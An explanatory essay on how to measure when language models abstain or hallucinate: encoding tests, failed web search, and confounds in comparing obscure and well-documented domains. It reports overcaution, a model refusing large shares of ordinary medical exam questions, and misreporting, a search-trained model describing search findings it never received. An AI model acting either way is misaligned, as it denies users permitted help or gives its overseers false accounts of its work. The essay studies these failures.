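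The researchers dropped a fact if every reply to a pair of questions about it was an abstention or only partly correct. This removed 1–4% of the facts for most models, so it can't have changed the profiles much. But the exclusion leaves open the main question for a study of refusal rates, which is whether models abstain more on facts they never learned than on facts they can't recall.

### Asking again and again

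The simplest of the other tests for hidden facts is to repeat the question. Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as missing if none of a model's six answers was right. But a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get all six wrong about a quarter of the time.

More attempts make it less likely that knowledge will be wrongly judged missing, but more likely that the model will guess the right answer by chance. If the choir could have begun in any of 100 years, a model guessing at random would name the right one at least once in 128 attempts about 72% of the time. One correct answer in 128 is therefore poor evidence that a model knows a year, though it would be better evidence that it knows an unusual surname.

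In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to try to make models give correct answers that they otherwise produced only rarely. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions without written reasoning and were rewarded for correct answers. They were then tested on facts that weren't in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a standard closed-book test, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen.

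The researchers had also asked each test question 128 times before training. Of the questions the models had previously failed, the trained models answered about 52% correctly where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and still answered 6–13% correctly where it had never appeared. Since the training covered other facts, Yang and colleagues argue that it made stored facts easier to produce. Their view is supported by a test allowing 256 attempts per question, in which the untrained models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones.

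Training may also have taught the models the style of answer expected on the test. This can't explain most of the gain, because ordinary training on example answers gave Qwen only 2 points and Llama none. Better guessing is harder to rule out, especially for the 6–13%.

The method failed on SimpleQA, where all three models stayed at about 4–5%. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of correct answers to reward. It is just as plausible that the models lacked most of the facts, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. It is therefore least informative about obscure subjects, where it matters most whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it.

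### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of the right answer and let them finish it. The idea comes from research on people who can't quite recall a word but can say it once they hear its first sound. Across 16 open models, supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers with at least two tokens.

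The cue can give the answer away. A model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" from a "P". The problem can be worse with dates, because some models split numbers into groups of three digits. The cue for 1987 would then be "198", which leaves only ten possible years.

As a control, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and cued each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. A question about an Olympic host city might get "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They matched the tokens so that the model assigned both about equal probability before the cue. The four models tested changed their answers about as often after the wrong cue as after the right one, but they continued the right cue more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where 50% would be chance.

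This suggests that the models had stored some information about many of these answers. It is weak evidence about any single question, because the models favoured the right cue only 60–67% of the time.

Sok and colleagues also tested whether the models could reach the same answers by reasoning, with 16 attempts per question. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 77% of the questions that the cue had helped it get right, compared with 59% of all the questions it had first got wrong. Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoding uses the source passage and excludes thinking, although Sok and colleagues describe the reasoning test as the same criterion. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the two methods identify the same facts.

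### Looking inside the model

A probe, the simple classifier that Brzezinka used to measure familiarity, can also predict whether an answer is correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained one on the internal activity of each of three open models. They then asked each model about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge as the share of all right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

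One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. The researchers' example includes two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs. The probe ranked it higher in all eight, and put "Volvo Buses" first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

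On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from the models' outputs, though the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to those lists, the probe ranked it above every wrong one about one time in six, or for 9% of all questions (7.2% under a stricter definition).

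A probe may respond to something other than the fact. For example, it might detect that the model is unsure of "BMW", which doesn't show that the model has learned the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this problem with probes that judge one answer at a time, and argue that ranking all the answers to the same question is much better evidence. A probe could still rank a name first because it suits the question, such as a Polish surname for the wife of a Polish writer. To check, a tester could add wrong answers that are as plausible and as rare as the right one, and count how often the probe ranks them first.

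| Test | What the tester needs | How a guess can look like knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the source passage | The passage and ordinary access to the model | The passage narrows the options |
| Repeated sampling | Ordinary access | Enough attempts will hit the answer by luck |
| First-token cue | The right answer and control over how the reply starts | The cue excludes most wrong answers |
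| Reinforcement learning | The ability to retrain the model | Training may improve guessing |
| Internal probe | The model's internal activity and labelled answers | The probe may detect plausibility or doubt |

Only the first two tests are practical for most closed models. A fact that all five tests fail to find may still be stored in the parameters, so a tester can more confidently call it "not found" than "absent".

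### Is it an error to abstain on an encoded fact?

Suppose a model can fill in a choir's founding year when given the start of a sentence from a parish web page, but replies "I don't know" when asked for the year directly. On one view, this reply is an error because the model has stored the year and should have given it. Simhi and colleagues lean toward this view, since they recommend abstention or outside sources when a model lacks a fact, but better prompts or changes to its internal activity when it has stored the fact.

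On another view, the reply is correct, because the model can't produce the year in answer to that question and would have been wrong if it had tried. We wouldn't normally call a person dishonest for saying "I don't know" when a name was on the tip of their tongue, though "I can't remember" would be more precise.

The choice greatly affects a model's score. In this made-up example, when a model answers without thinking, it abstains on 100 questions, all of which it would have got wrong if forced to answer immediately. It never learned 20 of the facts, but it has encoded the other 80 and could recall 50 of those with thinking.

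| Abstention counts as an error if... | Errors out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model has encoded the fact | 80 |
| The model would have answered correctly at once | 0 |
| The model would have answered correctly with thinking | 50 |

The first rule is a poor way to score replies. It requires an encoding test for every question, and whenever the test misclassifies a guess as knowledge, an honest abstention is scored as an error. It also penalises the model for abstaining when it could only have answered wrongly, which encourages the guessing that the penalties described earlier are meant to prevent. Someone who wants the choir's founding year is better off with "I don't know" than with a false date, whether or not the true one is in the model's parameters.

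The second rule fits selective abstention, and a tester can apply it by asking the model to answer the questions it declined, as Pan and colleagues did. However, the rule never penalises poor recall. If an update left a model unable to recall half of what it had learned, and it abstained each time recall failed, those abstentions would all count as correct. The loss would show up as lower accuracy, which is another reason to report accuracy and abstention together.

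The third rule suits a system that can choose how long to think. Under this rule, abstaining immediately is premature for 50 of the questions and sensible for the rest. The model would need to distinguish facts it might still recall from facts it never learned. Simhi and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do this to some extent using a model's internal activity, so at least part of the necessary signal exists. A model that used this signal could think longer when it might still recall the fact, and abstain or search when it had never learned it.

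## Failed search: models with access to documents

When a model without a search tool answers "I don't know" to a question about the year the village choir was founded, the tester learns something about what the model can recall. If the model can search, the same answer might mean that it didn't search, that the year isn't online, or that the search engine missed the only page that includes it.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a test of 1,884 questions for models that search. Many of the questions concern obscure subjects or combine several facts. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, and the researchers removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The table compares the results with those from the leaderboard's closed-book test.

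| Model | Correct, closed-book | Abstained, closed-book | Correct, with search | Abstained, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

The table shows that a model can still answer wrongly when its search fails. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with search, but its hallucination rate was about 73%, compared with 37% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The two tests use different questions, so the table doesn't show how search affected the answer to any particular question. The scores also don't show why Claude abstained on one question in six. To find out, a tester would need the log of what each model searched for, received and opened.

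### Five ways to miss the choir

Suppose a tester asks a model with a search tool what year the choir began, and the correct answer is 1987. The model's attempt to answer can fail at five points.

| Failure | What happens with the choir | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't search | It abstains at once or answers from memory | The log contains no search |
| No document exists | The parish never put the year online | The log contains searches but no page with the year, and a separate, thorough search finds none either |
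| A document exists but the search misses it | The results list only a larger choir in the next town | The parish page is online but isn't in the results |
| The model ignores or misreads the document | It doesn't open the parish page, or gives the year when the church bought its organ | The page is in the results or the model's input, but the reply doesn't match it |
| The document is false | A local history site says 1978, and the model repeats it | The reply matches a page that contradicts the reference answer |

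The log records only what the model's own searches returned, so it isn't proof that no document exists. If none exists, abstaining is the right reply rather than a search failure.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) automates part of this diagnosis for questions about a fixed collection of documents. It uses citations to distinguish answers that relied on the wrong document, relied on the wrong page of the right document, or misread the right page. People made these errors on 2.2%, 4.6% and 9.4% of questions respectively. The method could misclassify a system that read the right page but cited another.

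### Abstaining without looking

In *Attribute or Abstain*, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026) asked three systems for details such as the website and head-office city of 66 companies in six African countries. The researchers had invented 24 of the companies. One of the systems, Konexium, was a research product from their own work on company data.

Konexium left blank 89% of the details that had no public answer, but this overstates how well it abstained because, according to its logs, it started no research for 45 of the 66 companies. For the 21 it did research, it left only 55% of such details blank. Of the 24 invented companies, it did not research 19 and reported other, real companies for the remaining five, so it never declined an invented company after looking for it. Asked about the fictitious "Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd", it returned 17 firms, apparently because it took the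 question as a request for business services.

An AI judge decided whether web pages supported the systems' claims, and the researchers' attempt to validate the judge against human annotators failed. This makes the study's accuracy figures less reliable, but the count of 45 doesn't depend on the judge.

A model can also search and then barely read the results. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models given the same search results answered between 2.6% and 76% of questions without opening a page, relying on the short extracts in the results list or on memory. Of these answers, 6.4% were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Both out-of-date rates pool several models, so part of the difference may come from weaker models opening fewer pages.

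### Supplying the right document

The simplest way to locate a fault is to put the right document in the prompt and ask again. If the answer becomes correct, the original fault probably occurred before the reading stage. If the answer is still wrong, the model has trouble reading or using the document.

A model may answer differently just because it has some text, so the tester also supplies an irrelevant document as a control. In a made-up example, a model first fails on 100 questions about choirs while using its own search.

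| Document | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the model found | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| The page that gives the year | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| A page about another choir | 6 | 40 | 54 |

With the right page, the model corrects 80 answers and misreads the page in the other 20 cases. But it also gets six right with a useless page, through luck or memory, so the 80 corrections are slightly weaker evidence of a fault before reading than they appear. The useless page also cuts abstentions from 70 to 40, so a tester who had supplied only the right page might have credited the whole fall in abstentions to the evidence on it. A stricter control would be the parish page with the year deleted, since an unrelated page may be easy for the model to dismiss.

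A supplied page is also easier to use than one among ten search results, so the test can miss reading errors that the model would make in normal use. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) instead narrows the search in steps, from all the company filings to only the right filing, then to only the right pages. An improvement at one step shows how much the system was losing there.

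Small models often fail to answer a question even when given a passage that contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 such failures from four models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the largest model, 61% of the failures were replies with no meaningful connection to the passage, and 24% were refusals. A model with search that replies "I don't know" may therefore have retrieved the answer but failed to use it.

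### When the documents are enough

The supplied-document test requires the tester to know which document is right. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right document or the right answer. The text a model received is *sufficient* if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is when a choir was founded, a page that says "The choir gave its first concert in 1988" is insufficient, because the choir may have started earlier.

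People labelled 115 questions and their accompanying texts using this definition, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time. The table shows how three models, all now old, replied to these questions.

| Model | Sufficient text: abstained | Sufficient text: incorrect | Insufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
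| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

The models abstained far more often on questions where the text was insufficient, but Gemini and Claude still gave wrong answers to more than a third of those questions. There were only 52 such questions, so each reply changes a percentage by about two points.

Under this definition, a false document is sufficient if it gives a definite answer. If the history site wrongly says 1978, a model that repeats the date appears to have misread a good source. Joren and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which the source and the reference answer disagreed. A tester therefore has to check the source before concluding that the model misread it.

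They also report that models abstain less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers call this paradoxical and suggest that any text makes a model more confident. But these figures seem to come from FreshQA, a test of changing facts, where 77% of the texts had enough information to answer the question. Much of the drop may have occurred because the documents let the models answer more questions.

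### After an empty search

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) built a cleaner test of what models do when search fails. They ran 557 questions that Wikipedia can answer, first with the relevant articles in the search collection and then without them. In the second run, they also blocked every passage containing the answer, so a correct reply had to come from memory or a guess.

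Search tools usually return their best matches even when none is any good. The researchers compared such a tool with one that reported finding no reliable results, and with another that also suggested a new query or the answer "unknown". The table shows abstention rates for the 257 questions from Natural Questions, with the articles removed.

| Model | Irrelevant passages | "No reliable results" | With the suggestion |
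|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 34% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 3% | 5% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Without a warning, models often used the irrelevant text, and 65% of their wrong answers copied a phrase from it. An empty list also helped, though slightly less than the explanation. It raised Haiku's abstention rate to 25% and Qwen3-8B's to 86%.

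Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never abstained. When the search tool found nothing and the model answered incorrectly, its reasoning described a finding it had never received in 72% of cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. After the "no reliable results" message, it answered 46% of the questions correctly and another 46% incorrectly, though the wrong answers may be overcounted because a program graded them by matching text. An instruction in the main prompt to say "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 21%. Almost all the extra abstentions replaced correct answers from memory, which fell from 42% to 22%, while wrong answers fell only from 53% to 51%.

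These questions are about Wikipedia subjects, which a large model has a good chance of remembering. Answering from memory after a failed search would probably work much less well for subjects with little online documentation, such as village choirs.

Failures of real search tools are also hard to detect automatically. The strictest detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried was a language model that judged the search results. It reported a failure for 61% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items, but also for 28% of the answerable ones.

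*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that no search could answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Abstention in the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, though it rose slightly in Kimi-K2.

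The content of the retrieved documents seemed to matter more. The models abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when all the documents appeared to support an answer, but on 89–99% when all of them indicated that there was no answer. The questions in these groups differ, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

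### Two sources that fail together

When a subject has little text online, a model has less to learn from and a search engine has less to find. This makes search less helpful for facts that the model never learned, which is where it should be most useful.

In a made-up example, a model can recall the founding years of 10 out of 100 choirs, and its search tool can find the years of 40. The 10 choirs it can recall are probably the ones with the most web pages, so the search tool finds those too, leaving 60 choirs with neither source. If memory and search failed independently, that number would be about 54. A higher abstention rate for choirs than for museums could come from failures of memory, search or both.

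Search programs may also handle obscure names badly, even when a page about them exists. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) discusses "dense" retrievers, which compare numerical representations of the question and the text instead of matching words. These retrievers do much worse than keyword search on simple questions about people, places and things, and they work mainly for names that were common in their training data.

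In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how search affects answers about popular and obscure subjects. The score, like the Omniscience Index, is right answers minus wrong ones. Without documents, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 21% for popular subjects, 11% for the middle group and 8% for obscure ones. Adding web pages and a database lowered the score for popular subjects by 4 points and raised it by 7 for the middle group and 6 for obscure subjects, which cut the gap between popular and obscure subjects from 13 points to 3.

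Across all subjects, the extra material cut GPT-4 Turbo's abstentions from 53.0% to 26.3%. Accurate answers rose by 10.1 percentage points, but wrong answers rose by 16.6. The smaller gap is also only weak evidence that web search can make up for thin documentation, because the database held structured facts about the subjects.

Yang, Sun and colleagues estimated that 50 web pages contained the answer for 93% of questions written from web content but only 74% of those written from databases. They link the lower figure to obscure subjects. But the annotators had taken the answers to the web questions from search results, so a high figure was almost guaranteed for those questions. The database questions also covered popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects about equally.

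The accuracy gap between popular and obscure subjects can remain large in other systems. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested SKIP, a system that looks up facts to answer questions about images. Its accuracy was 74% for subjects with over 10,000 Wikipedia views a month and 41% for those with under 100. In a review of 1,200 failures, the subject was missing from the document collection in 26%, the subject was there but the search missed it in 12%, and the system found the right text but answered wrongly in 8%. The remaining failures had other causes, such as ambiguous questions.

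The paper attributes the popularity gap to the collection because a second system had a similar gap, but both systems could share a weakness that causes it. "Missing" means missing from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and other websites may well cover the subject.

### Does "no results" mean "it doesn't exist"?

The statement "I found no page about this choir" describes the result of a search. A failed search supports the claim that no page exists only if the search would probably have found one. It supports the claim that the choir doesn't exist only if a real choir would probably have a page.

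Suppose half the choirs in a test have a web page. If the search tool finds 95% of those pages, the chance that no page exists after a failed search is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

If it finds only 40% of them, the chance falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. A search that returns no results is therefore weaker evidence when the subject is one that search engines handle poorly.

In Gibba and colleagues' test on African companies, the simple web-search system left every detail blank for all 24 invented companies. Overall, 85% of its blanks were for details with no public answer, but most of those were for the invented companies. Judging by the published figures, about half the blanks for real companies were misleading, because a public page gave the answer.

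Even the label "no public answer" depends on a search. The researchers used a separate search agent, which confirmed that 143 details were public. They added 55 more only because a tested system had cited a page that gave the answer. Some of the 32 details they labelled unanswerable may also have public answers.

Language makes a failed search harder to interpret. A Mozambican choir might have several pages in Portuguese and none in English, so an English search could return nothing. The African study asked about each country's companies in only one language and set its web search to that language. The web-search system found 80% of the available details in Portuguese and 76% in English, while a keyword search of a fixed set of pages found 53% in Portuguese and 65% in English. These results suggest that search can work well in the right language, but they don't show how much an English search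 for Mozambican companies would miss.

A model that has searched only in English can justifiably say that it found no English-language page about the choir. It would need better evidence, such as a complete register of choirs in the area, to say that the choir does not exist.

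## Comparing domains fairly

Suppose a model has a hallucination rate of 50% for museums and 60% for choirs. Choirs have less documentation, but the two sets of questions may differ in other ways that affect the rate just as much. The table lists eight of these differences.

| Difference between domains | Likely effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | More errors and abstentions, which can look like an effect of thin documentation | Match the type of fact, the precision required and the number of steps |
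| Easier guessing | Higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate | Estimate how many guesses are right and correct for it |
| Answer format | Listed options help guessing, and an "unknown" option can raise abstention | Use short open answers in every domain |
| Policy refusals | More apparent abstention and a lower hallucination rate, mainly in medicine and law | Label them separately and leave them out |
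| Recent facts | More errors and abstentions, even for subjects with plenty of text online now | Use facts that long predate the end of the training data |
| Language | Lower accuracy and more needless abstention in less common languages | Ask each question in both English and the local language |
| Grader knowledge | Without reference answers, more false answers pass in obscure domains | Supply references and check the grader in each domain |
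| Filtering out what models know | Lower accuracy, especially where the filter removed most | Choose questions before testing any model |

### Lucky guesses

In domain B of the earlier example, the model had learned the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions. It guessed on half of the other 800 and abstained on the rest. If every guess is wrong, its hallucination rate is 400 ÷ 800, or 50%. If a quarter of the guesses are right, 300 are wrong, and the rate falls to 300 ÷ 700, or 43%. Accuracy rises from 20% to 30%. Both figures improve even though the model has learned no more answers and abstains just as often.

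Two domains could therefore differ by seven points just because one has answers that are easier to guess. "Which country is the museum in?" has a few likely answers, while "When was the choir founded?" might have a hundred. A tester who knows what share of guesses are right can undo the effect:

guesses = wrong answers ÷ (1 − share of guesses that are right)

Here, that gives 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400 guesses. Adding the 400 abstentions brings back the 800 unknown questions and the rate of 50%.

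A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, but models can guess much better than that. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right answers in a judicial exam with the questions hidden. The researchers removed items that one model could guess, until it scored 20.4% on the rest. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining items right without seeing the questions. The share of correct guesses therefore needs to be measured separately for each model.

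The answer options a question lists can also change how often a model abstains. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average. An unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. On questions with four options, the extra choice made little difference.

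The researchers then removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had used it. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But the score suggests that the models could solve about a third of these problems and were guessing at the rest, so many of the abstentions were reasonable.

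### Difficulty and filtering

In a study of documentation, it would be a mistake to match museum and choir questions by how often models get them right. An obscure fact is hard for a model partly because so little text mentions it, so matching on difficulty would remove the effect the tester wants to measure. The same problem applies to difficulty estimates from item response theory, a method from exam design that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this method to language models.

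*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) uses human answers to measure question difficulty. Applying that method here would only partly correct for differences in difficulty between domains, since people also know more about famous subjects. Matching questions by form is safer. For example, a question about a founding year is comparable to another question about a founding year, but not to one asking for the name of the third treasurer.

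Filtering questions by what models get wrong, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience, distorts accuracy in a similar way. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 museum questions and 20 of 100 choir questions, and a filter removes three-quarters of the ones it gets right. Its accuracy falls to 50% on museums and 6% on choirs, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 44. The hallucination rate doesn't change, because it's calculated only from questions the model didn't answer correctly. But a filter that kept only questions models answered wrongly, and so dropped abstentions, would raise it.

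Filtering can also favour some models over others. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that model rankings changed, with a lot of random variation, as the researchers used stronger models to select the questions. Testers who need a filter should at least report how many questions they removed from each domain and keep an unfiltered sample for comparison.

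### Medicine, recent events and other languages

Policy refusals could badly distort a comparison between medicine and other domains. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions on five of eight medical tests. On two of them, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as physiology and how drugs act on receptors. The researchers couldn't identify the rule behind the refusals, but it seems unlikely that the model declined standard exam questions because it didn't know the answers.

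Suppose 1,000 medical questions produce 600 right answers, 100 wrong ones and 300 refusals. The hallucination rate is 25%, because 100 of the 400 questions not answered correctly got a wrong answer. If 200 of the refusals were policy refusals, leaving them out would double the rate to 50%. Testers can look for policy refusals by including facts that any large model must know. A model that declines to state a textbook fact about a common drug probably has the information.

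The grader also needs a rule for cautious answers. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains only safety disclaimers, and as an answer if it answers the question and also includes disclaimers. Under that rule, a model judge found no refusals in 1,600 replies about altered medical evidence, so medical questions don't always lead to refusals.

Recent events cause a different problem. A museum that opened last month may have hundreds of web pages, none of which were in the model's training data. A tester who measured documentation on today's web would put the museum in the well-documented group, and the model's errors about it would make documentation seem to matter less than it does.

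A model may have learned the answer to a question in a different language from the one the tester uses. *MKA* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a prompt in one language doesn't necessarily draw on what a model knows in another. The language of the prompt can also affect how often a model declines to answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, multilingual models spotted the unsolvable ones about equally well in all three languages, but declined more of the solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. If the choirs in a study are mostly Greek and the museums mostly British, an effect of language could easily be mistaken for an effect of documentation.

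### Graders that know one domain better

Without a reference answer, a language-model grader can probably check when a national museum opened, but not when a village choir began. It would catch false museum dates but accept false choir dates, making the tested model look more reliable on choirs than it is. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. A reference answer helps, though the grader may then reject correct answers that the reference omits. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines cases where a grader's own knowledge causes errors even when it has a reference.

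Agreement between model judges and human graders varies widely across published studies. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge agreed with a person on 98–100% of replies to three kinds of factual question. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers questions about statutes, agreement was 88.3%. Most of the disagreements there were acceptable answers that the judge had marked incorrect, and these made up more than a quarter of all the answers it marked incorrect. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), the best of three judges reached only 68.7% on the stricter of two measures. These studies used different judges and labels, so the subject is only part of the reason for the variation. Still, checking a grader on simple trivia gives a tester little idea of how it performs on law.

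### Prompts that change the abstention rate

Even with well-matched questions, a difference between domains can appear or disappear depending on the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. Following the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed, Moon used a main prompt that instructed the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold.

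| Prompt, with the threshold at 75% where it states one | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| No scoring rule | 4% |
| The scoring rule | 20% |
| The same rule in two other wordings | 10% and 35% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The scoring rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With that extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one point. The models responded much more to being offered a set phrase than to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept answering as the stated penalty for errors rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

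Moon's models are far smaller than the leading ones, which did abstain more at higher thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' tests. Still, the table shows that very high or very low abstention rates make domains hard to compare. When the average rate is 91%, the rate for choirs can't be much higher than the rate for museums, and when it is 4%, there are few abstentions in either domain to compare. A prompt that produces a middling rate is more informative, and a domain gap that appears under only one prompt is weak evidence.

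The same prompt also affects models differently. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then abstained on more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. That made their results usable, but it meant the two models were tested with a different prompt from the other twelve.

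It is less clear whether prompts can improve *which* questions a model declines. Cautious prompts made little difference to this in Pan and colleagues' tests, but *I-CALM* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its prompts asked for a confidence estimate, announced the rewards for answering and abstaining, and added guidance on honesty. In 14 of 15 settings, this combination scored best on a measure of how well models chose which questions to decline, though it couldn't make up for a severe lack of knowledge on SimpleQA Verified.

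### AbstentionBench and reasoning settings

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that nobody could properly answer as asked. Some have a false premise, some depend on personal opinion, and others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg.

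The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and sometimes invented the missing information. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) describing when not to answer raised abstention in both kinds of model, without many more needless refusals.

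These results don't transfer directly to museums and choirs. When a question leaves out the dog's weight, a careful reader can spot the flaw without knowing obscure facts. The grader was also a small model whose grades matched human grades on only 88% of replies, and none of the models tested is current.

Zhao and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because they tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book factual questions. Their "hallucination ratio" is the share of *all* questions that a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, more reasoning raised this ratio by about 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and 15 for GPT-5 mini, but lowered it by 4.4 for Grok-3 mini. These changes came mostly from how often the models attempted an answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at a lower reasoning setting. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped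 giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead of answering correctly.

This may be compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models recall facts, though the two seem to conflict. Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared some thinking with more. Zhao and colleagues agree that switching thinking on can help, so most of the benefit may come from the first bit of thinking.

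Other studies found smaller or opposite effects. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in an artificial grid world, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a small thinking budget cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's premature psychiatric diagnoses from 24.2% to 18.9%, but a larger one brought them back to 23.2%. The model declined about 71% of the cases that had enough information.

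A tester should therefore use the same reasoning setting in every domain, then repeat the comparison at a second setting. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that switching thinking on or changing the effort level can also change hidden parts of the prompt, so a difference between the two settings may not be due to reasoning alone. On open models, capping the number of thinking tokens avoids this problem.

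### Facts that nobody has put online

The easiest questions to write are about facts already online. Pan and colleagues, for example, used 2,000 questions generated from Wikipedia. Such questions leave out the least documented facts, which matter most here.

Suppose there are 1,000 choirs, and the founding years of 300 are online. A model knows 60 of those and none of the others. A test built from web pages would report an accuracy of 20%, but the model's accuracy across all choirs is 6%. The error would be much smaller for museums if nearly all their founding years are online, so the test would make the two domains look more alike than they are.

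To find the missing facts, a tester has to start with a list of choirs, such as a national register or a federation's membership roll, rather than a list of web pages. The founding years might then come from minute books, concert programmes or old newspapers in a county archive. A choir's secretary may also know the year, but it is better to ask for a dated document, because people misremember dates and some may count the first concert as the founding. Archives are biased too, since a choir that kept its minutes for sixty years is probably also more likely to have a website.

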